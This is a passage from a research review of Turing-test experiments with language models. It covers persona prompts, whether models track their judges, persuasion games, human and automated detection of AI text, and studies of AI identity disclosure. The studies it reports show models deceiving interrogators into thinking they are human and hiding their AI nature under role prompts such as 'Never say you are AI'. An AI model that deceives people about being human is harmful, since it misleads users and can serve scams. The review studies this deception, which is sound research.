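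New signs of AI can also appear. When Hasan and colleagues asked their participants how they had judged the AI patients, 18 of the 55 mentioned marks of AI such as the long dash. Jones and Bergen's detailed list of reasons from 2023 includes formatting and a ChatGPT-like tone but has no category for dashes. A prompt can remove dashes as easily as apostrophes, so each new sign may help judges only until prompt writers learn about it.

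This makes results harder to compare over time. LLaMa's lower win rate among Prolific workers in the later, 15-minute games, for example, could partly reflect people's growing familiarity with that style of writing. Even if an old persona's score clearly fell, that wouldn't show that models had become worse at deceiving people, because a new persona might score as well as the old one once did. To separate changes in people from changes in models, researchers would have to keep testing an old model with its old prompt, which would show how people are changing, while also looking for the best prompt for each new model.

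## Does passing show that the model reads its judge in real time?

Jones and Bergen explain GPT-4.5's success by how closely it matched interrogators' ideas of people and machines. But a model can match those ideas without knowing what they are. A win has at least three possible explanations, which imply very different amounts of social skill.

### Three explanations of a win

The model may write in a *fixed style* that suits most interrogators, whoever is asking. It may also *fit its replies* to each message, answering sensibly and in character, which takes a good grasp of language but doesn't require inferring what the interrogator believes. Or it may *track the interrogator*, inferring what she sees as signs of a human or a machine and choosing its words accordingly.

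Suppose Dana types "bots always fake typos now lol". A witness with only a fixed style might send "nm, kinda tired", which it could have sent to anyone. A witness that fits its replies to her messages might send "haha ikr theyre so obvious", which answers her but leaves out an apostrophe just after she has said she distrusts such mistakes. A witness that tracks her beliefs would start to spell carefully because she now associates typos with bots.

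These abilities build on each other, since a model that tracked Dana's beliefs would still have to give sensible replies. The explanations differ on how many of these abilities a model needs to win.

| Situation | Fixed style is enough | Fitted replies are enough | Winning requires tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers write all the model's messages before the game | It still does well | It loses | It loses |
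| Other people read the transcript | They find it as convincing as the interrogator did | They find it as convincing as the interrogator did | They find it less convincing if their expectations differ from hers |
| The interrogator has unusual expectations | It loses more often | It loses more often | It adjusts and still does well |

### Who worked out what interrogators expect?

Jones and Bergen, not the model, chose the winning character after testing five prompts and seven models. They could also draw on thousands of verdicts from their earlier studies, in which interrogators had explained what made a witness seem human or artificial.

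This kind of selection can produce a witness that suits its judges without understanding them. Suppose researchers test several simple rock, paper, scissors programs on the public and keep the one that wins most. If people tend to open with rock, the winner will be a program that opens with paper. It will keep beating new opponents even though it has no information about them.

The same models did much worse when prompted to seem human without being given a character to play. Jones and Bergen conclude that even very capable models "cannot easily infer" which behaviour will seem human. Bergen likewise told UC San Diego that the models may be better at seeming human than at working out how to do it.

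This is evidence against tracking as the main reason for the wins. The models without a persona had the same goal, the same general abilities and similar interrogators. If they had been good at reading those interrogators, they should have been able to make up for much of what the persona supplied. But they had little time to do so, because a typical conversation contained about four messages from the witness, and the first might already have given the wrong impression.

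Knowing what people generally expect is also different from reading one person, and the no-persona games mainly tested the first skill. Newer models may be better at it. In the Finnish experiment by Segersven and Henttonen, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona prompt, with a list of things to avoid: balanced, analytical arguments, a textbook-like structure, constant friendly validation, and understanding everything too quickly. The list describes well how chatbots give themselves away, so Bergen's remark fits the models of 2025 better than it fits ChatGPT 5.2.

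However, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote this prompt before any interrogator had typed anything, and the researchers used it in all 36 games. It didn't have to be tailored to each interrogator, because many of them shared the mistaken belief that colloquial Finnish is a sign of a human. Sixteen of the 36 interrogators gave colloquial Finnish as a reason for an assessment, 23 times in all, and every time they took it as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. A model that writes colloquially can exploit this belief without finding out which interrogators hold it.

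### Deceiving people who only read the transcript

If a model wins by tailoring its replies to one interrogator, those replies should be less persuasive to someone else. Researchers can check this with displaced tests, in which people judge a witness from the transcript of another person's game.

In 2025, Rathi and colleagues gave 50 students transcripts from the two-party games that other students were playing in the same period. Each reader judged 50 transcripts, for a total of 2,500 judgments, or about four per transcript. The researchers ran half the live games, then half the readings, then the rest of each, so that the two groups would differ as little as possible.

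Rathi, Taylor and colleagues had run an earlier version, reported in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024). They used 500 transcripts from the public website of 2023, half with human witnesses and half with AI ones. They showed each of 109 students 50 transcripts, so about ten people judged each one. The table compares these readers with the interrogators who had played the games.

| | Live interrogators | Readers |
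|---|---|---|
| 2024 study: accuracy | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 2024 study: best GPT-4 persona judged human | 50.9% | 78% |
| 2025 study: accuracy | 64% | 60% |
| 2025 study: best GPT-4o persona judged human | 77% | 84% |
| 2025 study: people judged human | 71% | 73% |

In both studies, the best persona convinced readers at least as often as it convinced interrogators. Readers recognised ELIZA 85% of the time in the first study and 88% in the second, so they weren't calling everyone human. In 2025 they judged GPT-4o human only 30% of the time when its prompt did little more than tell it to persuade the interrogator. The persona therefore affected readers as much as one would expect if it simply made the model write in a style that most students find human.

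Deception that works on readers doesn't need to be tailored to the interrogator, but it still could be. Unlike the readers, the interrogators chose the questions and could see how long each reply took. If GPT-4o did tailor its replies, the extra persuasiveness might have cancelled out these advantages, leaving the two groups with similar results. The readers and interrogators in 2025 were also students at the same university, so replies tailored to one student would probably suit many of the others.

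The small gap in accuracy in 2025 was not statistically significant, though the data would also fit a true gap of around ten percentage points. The 16-point gap in 2024 was significant but is harder to interpret. The interrogators in those games were volunteers from social media, while the readers were undergraduates, so the readers may have done worse because they had different ideas about AI rather than because they couldn't ask questions. The much smaller gap in 2025, when both groups came from the same pool, suggests that this confound mattered.

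The change in how often readers agreed with interrogators suggests the same thing. Readers reached the same verdict as the interrogator 55% of the time in 2024, not much more than chance, and 68% of the time in 2025. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people from similar backgrounds have similar ideas about how humans and machines behave. If so, a fixed style can work very well on one group and less well on another, and a model that could read its interrogator would have an advantage when it didn't know which group she came from.

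Readers in 2025 still agreed with one another somewhat more (0.54) than with the interrogator (0.43), on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one is perfect agreement. Interrogators may therefore have responded to something the readers missed. The model could have been tailoring its replies to the interrogator, but the timing of the replies or the experience of being in the conversation would explain the difference equally well.

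Rathi and colleagues offer two reasons why live questioning helped so little. Interrogators may not have known which questions would expose a machine, or the models may have been good enough to answer most questions convincingly. If interrogators mostly asked ordinary questions, they also revealed little about what they were looking for, so even a model that could track them would have had little information to use.

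### GPT-4o as a judge

To steer an interrogator's beliefs, a model needs some idea of what will seem human or artificial to her. One way to test for this is to make the model the judge. Stuart Watt proposed this inverted test in 1996 to measure "naive psychology", the ordinary tendency to recognise minds like one's own. Watt wanted the machine to make the same judgments as people, including the same mistakes.

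In 2025, Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcripts that the students had read. It identified witnesses correctly 49% of the time, significantly less often than the readers or the live interrogators. It judged 81% of all witnesses human, so it recognised 92% of the people but only 25% of the AI witnesses. It judged the best GPT-4o persona human 95% of the time.

GPT-4o also did badly by Watt's standard. On the same scale, its agreement was 0.20 with the interrogators and 0.27 with the readers' majority view, well below the readers' agreement with one another. Agreement with human judges matters more for deception than accuracy does, because a deceiver has to know what people will believe, whether or not it is true.

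GPT-4o could pass as human with the right persona, but its own verdicts on transcripts were a poor guide to which ones would convince people. This fits the idea that a model can seem human without understanding how it does so. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers asked GPT-4o for its own verdict and never asked it to predict what a human interrogator would say. Some people are also good at things that they judge badly in others.

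The result also depends on the set-up. In the 2024 study, Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a judge, was right only 36.4% of the time and judged GPT-4's best persona human twice as often as it judged real people human. When they showed it 50 transcripts one after another in a single conversation, without telling it whether its verdicts were correct, its accuracy rose to 58%. Fifty transcripts are too few for a precise estimate, but GPT-4 could apparently judge better than its first results suggested. Newer models are better judges in at least some tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better than people at recognising AI-written answers to questions about short stories.

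### Could a fixed style be enough?

The strictest version of the fixed-style explanation is clearly wrong. Nobody can write a model's replies in advance, because interrogators ask about whatever they like. A witness that answered "nm, kinda tired" to a question about its job would soon look like a machine, however well it imitated a teenager's spelling. In the three-party games, interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions. (It isn't clear whether these messages exposed the models or whether better interrogators happened to send them.)

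Jones and Bergen argue that a model can't beat a real person with tricks alone, but their argument is about how convincing the model is, not how it convinces the judge.

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers throughout 85% of its games and makes a revealing mistake in the other 15%. When it makes no such mistake, both witnesses make sense, so the interrogator decides by style and picks the model as the human 85% of the time. The model then wins 72% of all its games (0.85 × 0.85), almost the same as GPT-4.5's win rate. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a model could beat real people with adequate answers and a popular style, without detecting what a particular interrogator thinks.

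Evidence that a model changed its behaviour in response to an interrogator's suspicions would be a stronger argument for tracking. A reply to "are you a bot?" isn't enough, because a persona prompt can include instructions for answering it. ChatGPT 5.2's prompt in Finland included an instruction to answer naturally that it was human. Mirroring isn't enough either, because a model that becomes more casual when the interrogator does may only be continuing the conversation in the same style, as language models tend to do.

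The published results therefore support a combination of a well-chosen style and fitted replies. They don't rule out tracking, but they don't require it.

### Tasks that require tracking another person's beliefs

Other experiments test this ability more directly by making success depend on it. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), Moore, Cooper and colleagues, including Jones, introduced a persuasion game called MindGames. They use "planning theory of mind" to mean the ability to act on someone's beliefs and desires to change what that person does, not just predict it.

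The persuader and the target discuss three proposals, each of which affects three things. In one version the proposals are AI policies that change the safety of AI systems, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose, say, proposal A. The target starts out preferring C and doesn't know four of the effects. It would choose A if it learned two of those four, but B if it learned all of them. The persuader can't lie, so it has to reveal the two effects that favor A and keep quiet about the other two.

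Which facts are helpful depends on the target's information and preferences. The persuader can see both on the screen in the "revealed" condition but has to ask about them in the "hidden" condition. The target is a simple program that answers such questions truthfully but provides no information unprompted, and flattery and rhetoric don't affect it.

A persuader who revealed facts at random would rarely win. If it names *n* facts, possibly repeating itself, its chance of success is

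(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the probability of naming neither of the two harmful facts. The part in brackets is the probability of naming both helpful ones, given that no harmful fact has come up. The highest result is 7.5%, at six facts.

People won 29% of their games in the hidden condition and 22% in the revealed one. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, won 78% in the revealed condition. In the hidden condition, its success rate was 11 percentage points below people's and not significantly better than a 10% benchmark for chance. It could work out what to say when it was shown what was in the target's mind, but it rarely found this out for itself. On its first turn, it revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people, and it asked fewer questions than they did. People's success rate rose as the conversation went on, while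 the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

Showing o1-preview an example of a successful game raised its success rate to 60%, and giving it an explicit menu of "ask" and "reveal" actions raised it to 80%, though each figure comes from only 20 games. As with the persona prompt, the model was able to behave in the right way but didn't reliably do so until people showed it how.

The follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), is even more relevant to the Turing test because it measured whether a model that fails to track its target can still persuade people. The newer reasoning model o3 played the same game. Against the program, it won 6% of its games in the hidden condition, while people won 29%. The researchers then replaced the program with people, who had to play someone with particular values. With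 these human targets, o3 won 51% of its games in the hidden condition and human persuaders won 34%, a difference that could be due to chance.

It did this while asking about the other player's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game. The researchers calculated that the facts it revealed would have persuaded the program in 2% of these games. In a third experiment, where the targets acted on their own real values, o3 won 43% of its hidden games and people won 37%.

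The human targets were not simply gullible, since they almost never chose worse for themselves than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. They also volunteered information that the program would not have revealed. Even so, o3 persuaded people at least about as well as other people did, without the careful questioning that the harder version of the task required. Winning against a person in conversation is therefore poor evidence that the model has worked out what that person thinks.

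These results are limited evidence about the Turing test. o3 did not play as a witness in the live tests discussed so far, and a witness who asked "what would convince you that I'm human?" might look suspicious, so a model would have to track the judge's thinking through hints. The human-target experiments were also small, because the researchers excluded many games in which the target had not followed the assigned or stated values at the start. In the second experiment, they kept 184 of 413 games. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that failing to persuade the program could reflect poor planning or bookkeeping as well as poor theory of mind.

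### Newer models that adapt to an opponent

More recent results are better for the models. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play rock, paper, scissors against several programs. The simplest program did not reason about its opponent's thinking, while the more advanced ones tried to anticipate the opponent's moves to different depths. To win consistently, a player had to notice how deeply the program was reasoning and reason one step further. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent and did better than the human participants.

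In a second game, an employee chose each day whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that accounted for how its choices affected the employee's expectations. As the employee, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less by default, but matched people when the researchers made it predict the employer's next move before choosing its own.

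A good score in this game doesn't always mean that the model read its opponent correctly. Making Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's move also raised its earnings from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round, even though most of its predictions were wrong. The extra step evidently helped for some reason other than accurate prediction.

These games give a model much more information than a Turing test does. GPT-5 played 40 rounds against each rock, paper, scissors program, with only three possible moves, and saw the result of every round. A witness may send four messages and never learns what the interrogator thinks of them. In the task by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 created true and false beliefs in simulated characters more successfully than people did, but its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. Like every other model and the human participants, it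 was better at creating true beliefs than false ones.

GPT-5 may therefore be able to track an interrogator, but its results as a witness don't show that it did, because people had supplied its persona. Jones and Bergen did not test GPT-5 without a persona, which would have been more informative about this ability. They also used the chat version of GPT-5, whereas Sohail and colleagues used the version that reasons before answering.

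### Experiments that would decide

The most direct experiment would compare a witness that can adapt to its interrogator with one that can't. Both would use the same model, persona and life story. One would receive the interrogator's messages exactly as she typed them. For the other, a separate program would first rewrite each message as a plain question, removing its style and any hint of what she suspected. For example, "ur typing like a bot, what did u even do today" would become "What did you do today?" This second witness could still give a fitting answer and draw on its earlier ones, but nothing in its input would show that the interrogator had become suspicious.

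If both witnesses won equally often, tracking the judge would add little to the model's success. Researchers would need many games to be confident of this. If the adaptable witness won 73% of the time and the other 63%, they would need about 340 games with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to make both witnesses reply after the same delay, because the rewriting takes time.

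Researchers could also vary what interrogators expect by telling a random half that current chatbots write formally and the other half that they fake slang and typing errors. The model would receive the same casual persona with both groups. A fixed style should do well with the first group and badly with the second. A model that adapted to its interrogators would change its style once someone in the second group hinted at what they expected, so the gap between the groups would shrink as the conversation went on.

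To rule out mirroring, some interrogators in the second group would have to write casually. A model that only copied their style would then become more casual, and so less convincing to them. Readers with each set of expectations could then judge the transcripts. If the model had tailored its replies, readers who shared the interrogator's expectations should find the replies more human than other readers do.

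Experiments with newer models could vary the persona. One group of witnesses might get no persona, another might write its own before the game and keep to it, and a third might be free to revise its persona during the game. A fourth could receive a short description of what its interrogator looks for, based on a survey the interrogator filled in beforehand. This would be equivalent to the revealed condition in MindGames. If the description helped a great deal but the freedom to revise didn't, the model would be able to use an interrogator's expectations but not discover them.

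Finally, researchers could pause the game and ask the model how likely the interrogator is to think it human, then ask her the same question. Comparing the answers would show whether the model's estimate was accurate, and its next few messages would show whether it used that estimate. Asking the model to explain its choice of words would be less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to explain its verdicts as a judge, it listed more detail and a more analytical tone as signs of AI, but in its actual verdicts it had treated both as signs of a human.

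## Can any person or program tell the difference?

Win rates are averages, so they could hide a few interrogators who almost always recognise the machine. The three-party experiments can't reveal such people, because nobody played enough games. In the five-minute study, 213 people completed four rounds as interrogators. If all of them had guessed every time, about 13 would have got all four right. Each person would need to play about 16 games for researchers to reliably tell someone who is right 80% of the time from someone who is guessing. Researchers have instead looked for groups of people who judge better than others.

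### Knowledge and practice

In their 2023 study, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were more accurate if they said they knew more about language models and if they had played more games. Age, gender, education and how often people used chatbots made no significant difference. The effect of knowledge came mostly from a gap between people who knew nothing about language models and people who knew at least a little.

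That effect is weaker than it looks. Since most witnesses were machines, an interrogator could score higher just by answering "AI" more often. Jones and Bergen repeated the analysis with a separate d′ for each interrogator, which corrects for this habit. They describe the results as similar, but no trait had a significant effect, including knowledge of language models. The new analysis could have missed a real effect of knowledge, because 47% of participants played only one game, and a single verdict gives almost no information about a person's d′.

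The evidence that practice helps is better. Experienced interrogators became more accurate about human witnesses as well as AI ones, so their higher scores didn't come just from learning that most witnesses were machines. They also did better against the same witness, so the improvement can't be explained only by later games being easier on average because the most convincing witness, GPT-4 with the Dragon prompt, mostly met first-time interrogators. The published rates imply that GPT-4 with the November prompt passed in 43% of interrogators' first games and about 28% of their later ones. Dragon's pass rate fell from 51% to about 43%, while real people's rose from 63% to about 68%.

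These players could learn from their mistakes because the website revealed the witness's identity after each game. But self-selection could also explain some of the improvement. Only 12% of participants played four or more games, and people who were good at the game may have been more likely to keep playing.

In the 2024 experiment, where each paid participant played once, Jones and Bergen found no effect of knowledge about AI on accuracy, possibly because most of these interrogators already knew something about language models and used chatbots at least monthly, leaving few novices to compare them with. The 2023 volunteers had also chosen to play a game they found through social media, and those who knew about AI may have tried harder. Age was the only trait that predicted accuracy in 2024, with older people doing worse.

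Age had no significant effect in the three-party studies. In the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen found that Prolific workers were more accurate if they were men, had played more rounds or thought AI was less intelligent. None of these effects was significant among the students, whose accuracy correlated only with their own estimate of how well they had done. The researchers tested about nine variables in each group, so chance alone would produce about one significant result across the two groups. No trait predicted accuracy in the 15-minute games. People who did research on language models or used chatbots every day were no more accurate than anyone else.

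Jones and Bergen report that accuracy in their five-minute study rose over successive rounds among the Prolific workers and did not change significantly among the students. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* criticises the study on the mistaken grounds that accuracy fell.

Familiarity with AI did help in *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested speech instead of text. The participants most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar, and younger people did better than older ones. None of the speech systems passed, so their voices probably still had flaws that experienced listeners could recognise. Experience with chatbots may be less useful in a text-based test because people mostly learn a chatbot's default writing style, which a persona prompt replaces.

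### Students and Prolific workers

The largest difference between groups of people was between the students and the Prolific workers in the five-minute three-party games. Students picked the real person in 272 of 447 games (61%), and Prolific workers in 272 of 576 (47%). With this many games, a 14-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Jones and Bergen suggest that the students benefited from sharing a background with the human witnesses, who attended the same university. A student could ask about the best place for lunch on campus or see whether a witness knew the latest slang. Prolific workers lived all over the country and had less in common.

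Students did better with every type of question except one, and their lead was largest for logic and maths and for current events. If local knowledge were the main reason, they should have had an advantage mostly when they asked about campus life. The results better fit a broader version of the hypothesis, that students may recognise how other students write, whatever the topic.

The human witnesses could also explain part of the gap. The persona was a 19-year-old, and the students were 21 on average, so a real student could sound just as young and casual. The average Prolific worker was 39, and may have seemed less like the interrogators' idea of someone chatting online. The students may also have paid more attention, since they did slightly better even against ELIZA, where a shared background should hardly matter, though that difference could be chance. Researchers could separate these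 explanations by having each group question the other group's witnesses.

The other studies don't settle the matter. In Temtsin and colleagues' study, the interrogators and witnesses also came from one university, but GPT-4-Turbo's formal prompt may have made it easy to recognise. In Wellyanto and colleagues' impersonation game, interrogators knew the target personally and still did not do significantly better than chance, although the set topics limited what they could ask. Even so, their confidence averaged 77% when the impostor was an AI and 80% when it was a person.

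A shared background therefore seems to help, but the students still usually picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over a fellow student.

### Which questions went with correct verdicts?

In 2023, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most often right when they wrote in a language other than English, tested the witness's sense of humour or asked about human experiences. They also did fairly well when they asked about specialised knowledge, the time or current events. They did worst when they asked about the weather or the witness's day or opinions.

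In 2024, interrogators who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time and those who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, compared with an average of about 60% across all games. In the three-party games, interrogators did best with odd remarks and attempts to override the model's instructions, and worst with questions about the weather and human experiences.

The weather is a poor topic because the model could guess, and an interrogator who didn't know where the witness was would have trouble checking the answer.

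The change for human experiences is more surprising. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from large amounts of text about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily imitate it. But that was also true of GPT-4, so it can't explain the change on its own. Newer models may be better at writing short, casual answers from this material. The three-party format may also matter, because the interrogator sees a real person's answer next to the model's, and the real one may be dull.

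The most accurate reasons interrogators gave afterwards concerned how directly a witness handled questions and whether it seemed to lack knowledge. Lack of knowledge is a risky sign to rely on, though, because the persona imitated it too.

All these figures are correlations, and some almost certainly don't show that the question helped the interrogator reach the right verdict. In 2024, interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but Jones and Bergen note that they probably did so because they had already recognised the machine. The accuracy of interrogators who made odd remarks may have a similar explanation. Someone who gets a strange reply from ELIZA may start typing nonsense back, and would have given the correct verdict anyway.

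Good interrogators may also prefer certain questions. Students asked about logic and maths more often than Prolific workers did and were more accurate in general, so these questions would be linked to higher accuracy in the combined results even if they didn't help.

Small samples add to the problem. In the enhanced test in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, interrogators who talked about the weather were right in 8 of 11 conversations, slightly above that experiment's average. Those who chose less common topics, such as humour and logic, were right 83% of the time, but that was only 5 of 6 conversations. Researchers would have to assign questions to interrogators at random to find out which ones expose a machine.

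### Can people learn to do better?

The best evidence on training comes from written texts rather than live chat. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI, and had to decide which was which. Those who were told after each pair whether they had been right were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who received no feedback.

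Besides improving people's judgement, the feedback presumably helped them quickly drop misleading rules. Several participants without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they kept using such rules, but this pattern didn't appear in the group with feedback. The interrogators who mistook GPT-4.5 for the human also got no feedback between rounds to help them correct their rules.

Feedback might therefore help a lot in a live test, at least against a persona people have met before. But someone who learns that lowercase slang suggests a machine could do worse against a new persona that writes carefully. Researchers would have to train people on one set of personas and test them on another to find out whether they had learned anything general.

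Payment for correct answers may help too, but nobody has isolated its effect. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* compared a simple test with an enhanced one that offered participants a bonus that could double their pay. They recognised a model with a persona in 18 of 41 games (44%) in the simple test and 22 of 31 (71%) in the enhanced test, but the tests also differed in other ways. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, sometimes deceived participants even when they were offered the bonus, although it has only about a four-hundredth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the LLaMa model in Jones and Bergen's experiments.

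The live results so far apply to ordinary people with little preparation, and a trained interrogator might do much better. To test this, Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying people for accuracy and letting them practise with feedback.

### Programs that judge the same games

Some programs do better than people on the same conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested programs on 557 of the five-minute three-party games. For each game, the program received one transcript of the interrogator talking to a person and one of the same interrogator talking to an AI, and had to pick the one with the person. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games.

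GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, was right 89% of the time when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% and GPT-5.5 scored 76%. Older and smaller language models did much worse. GPT-4 scored 48% and GPT-3.5 scored 40%, which means GPT-3.5 tended to mistake the machine for the human.

The persona had a large effect on how well both people and language models could tell the AI from a human. Based on the published percentages, 271 of the pairs included an AI with a persona.

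| Judge | All pairs (557) | AI without a persona, including ELIZA (286) | AI with a persona (271) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

In the games with a persona, the two language models did only slightly better than chance, and people did worse than chance. People were right 40% of the time, so reversing all their verdicts would have raised their accuracy to 60%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6.

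GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed with the persona. According to Hager and colleagues, GPTZero relies on how probable each word is given the words before it. Language models tend to choose more probable words than people do. A persona can change a model's vocabulary and punctuation without removing this pattern, and an interrogator who reads a handful of short messages has no way to calculate the probabilities.

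This approach works less well on ELIZA. GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games with it, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both recognised it every time. ELIZA uses stock replies written by people rather than choosing words by probability, so Hager and colleagues describe GPTZero as more of a language-model detector than an AI detector. Not every program of this type works. DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a text and checks how much less probable it becomes, scored 46%.

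A program that looked only at how often witnesses used each word couldn't tell the difference either, scoring 47%. DistilBERT, a small language model that Hager and colleagues trained on labelled examples from the same games, scored 78% on games it had not seen. The difference must therefore lie partly in how words are arranged, or in details such as punctuation that word counts usually ignore.

The transcripts contain evidence that interrogators missed. Prolific workers may be unable to tell a model from a person even when a program can easily do so from the same messages. Zhao and colleagues found the same with written answers about short stories. A claim that a model is "indistinguishable" from a person is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who or what is judging.

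The human result matters most for deception, because a person who believes the machine is human has a false belief even if a program would have identified the machine. GPTZero's result also shows that a judge can be very accurate without any theory of mind, since GPTZero only estimates how likely a text is to come from a language model. This weakens the case for using the inverted test to measure whether a machine understands people.

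The programs had some advantages over the interrogators. They could examine finished transcripts without typing questions, following two conversations or watching a clock. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the models they judged, and Hager and colleagues warn that they may have been trained on text from those models. Their training data may even include some of the games, because Jones and Bergen put the transcripts online in 2025. All the persona games used essentially the same character, so a different character might be easier or harder to detect.

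GPTZero would be less reliable in everyday use, where there is usually only one conversation to judge. When Hager and colleagues had it classify each witness separately, its accuracy was 77% instead of 89%. Suppose someone chats with 100 strangers, five of whom are machines, and the program is wrong 23% of the time about both people and machines. It would flag about 26 strangers as machines, and 22 of those would be people.

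## Which kinds of deception does the test leave out?

An AI witness in a live Turing test has to create one false belief, that it is human. Most deception involves more than that. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to run a romance scam. The criminal decides that the model should lie, and the victim, Tom, hasn't agreed to play a game. For the scam to succeed, Tom has to believe for weeks that he is talking to an army nurse called Claire, and he has to send her money. A live Turing test covers only the first few minutes, when Tom has to believe that he is chatting with a person.

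### Lying on request

Jones and Bergen told every language model in their three-party games to convince the interrogator that it was human. Their results therefore show how well the models deceive people on request, but not how often they would do so otherwise.

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of earlier research, Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish a model's capacity to persuade people from its tendency to deceive them. They discuss the Turing test under capacity, but add that it also gives implicit evidence of this tendency, because the models claimed to be human. That evidence is weak, since it shows only that the models didn't refuse to do so.

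A better way to study a model's inclination to deceive is to give it an ordinary role and ask what it is. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) asked six text models whether they were human or AI, in 20 different wordings. *RealityTest* (2026), a larger study from the UK's AI Security Institute, used questions from about 750 people in 49 countries. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) asked less directly, by having sixteen models in roles such as neurosurgeon explain how they had acquired their knowledge. The table shows how often the models acknowledged being AI.

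| Study | No character | With a character | Told to hide being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues, six text models | Almost 100% for most | Under 50% for most | Under 1.5% for all |
| *RealityTest*, its six most open models | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |
| Diep, sixteen models | Over 99% | 36% on average | Not tested |

The studies used different models and questions, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But in each study, models were less likely to admit to being AI when given a character to play, even though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. One of Gausen and colleagues' characters was just a 20-year-old woman called Jane, similar to the 19-year-old in the Turing-test persona. So the persona may produce some of the deception even without the instruction to win.

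Gausen and colleagues counted both lies and evasive answers among these failures to disclose. One model, for example, replied that the question was "kinda deep for me". In a Turing test, such an answer could work as well as a lie.

The 17 text models in *RealityTest* also differed greatly in how often they disclosed that they were AIs while playing a role, from 8% to 92% of the time. GPT-4o did so 13% of the time and GPT-5.1 86%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. These figures cover only direct questions, which made up 31% of what people wrote or said when asked to find out whether they were talking to an AI.

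Diep's second experiment suggests that the models were mostly following their roles. Under the neurosurgeon prompt, they admitted to being AI in 23% of answers. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised this only to 26%, but telling them to answer honestly about their "true nature" raised it to 67%. The models could evidently play a neurosurgeon and still admit to being AI, but many did so only when the prompt specifically allowed it.

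A model can therefore be good at deceiving people and still be honest in most ordinary roles. GPT-5 beat real people more often than not when Jones and Bergen told it to pass as human. GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, usually disclosed that it was an AI when *RealityTest* gave it no instructions about disclosure. But this honesty offers little protection against someone like Tom's scammer. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed about 90% of the time when it had no role, but under 5% of the time when its prompt included the sentence "Never say you are AI."

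Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to disclose that they are AI regardless of their instructions. Such a model would lose any Turing test in which the interrogator asked whether it was an AI, however human its style was. If win rates fall, researchers will have to check whether models have become worse at deceiving people or have started refusing to.

### Does playing a character count as deception?

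So far, this report has used "deception" to mean causing someone to hold a false belief. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the standard view among philosophers is that the deceiver must also cause that belief intentionally. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) does not require intent and defines deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth".

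GPT-4.5 with its persona fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception well, because it misled most interrogators while pursuing the outcome of being judged human. We can say this without settling whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. ELIZA is harder to classify because it also misled some interrogators, but its rules contain no goal of being judged human.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) uses a simpler machine to show why outputs alone can mislead researchers. One coin flip determines whether the machine announces that it will trade on insider information, and another determines whether it will tell the user. A quarter of the time it announces that it will make the trade and hide it, although nothing in the machine favours misleading anyone. Shkolnikov accepts that a broad definition like Park and colleagues' is useful for classifying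 risks, but considers it too coarse to explain why a model produced a particular statement.

One way to test for intent without looking inside the model is to ask whether it would have behaved differently if the outcome had been certain anyway. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes this test from work by Ward and colleagues. If the interrogator were guaranteed to choose the model whatever it wrote, a model whose only goal was to be judged human would no longer need to make up what it had for lunch. If it stopped pretending, its earlier lies would count as intentional by this test. A model with a persona might carry on as before, because it was instructed to play that character whether or not anyone believes it.

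Researchers could try this by telling a model halfway through a game that the interrogator had already voted for it. But the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might treat the announcement as part of the story. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that language models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play, which makes it hard to know what they believe about the situation.

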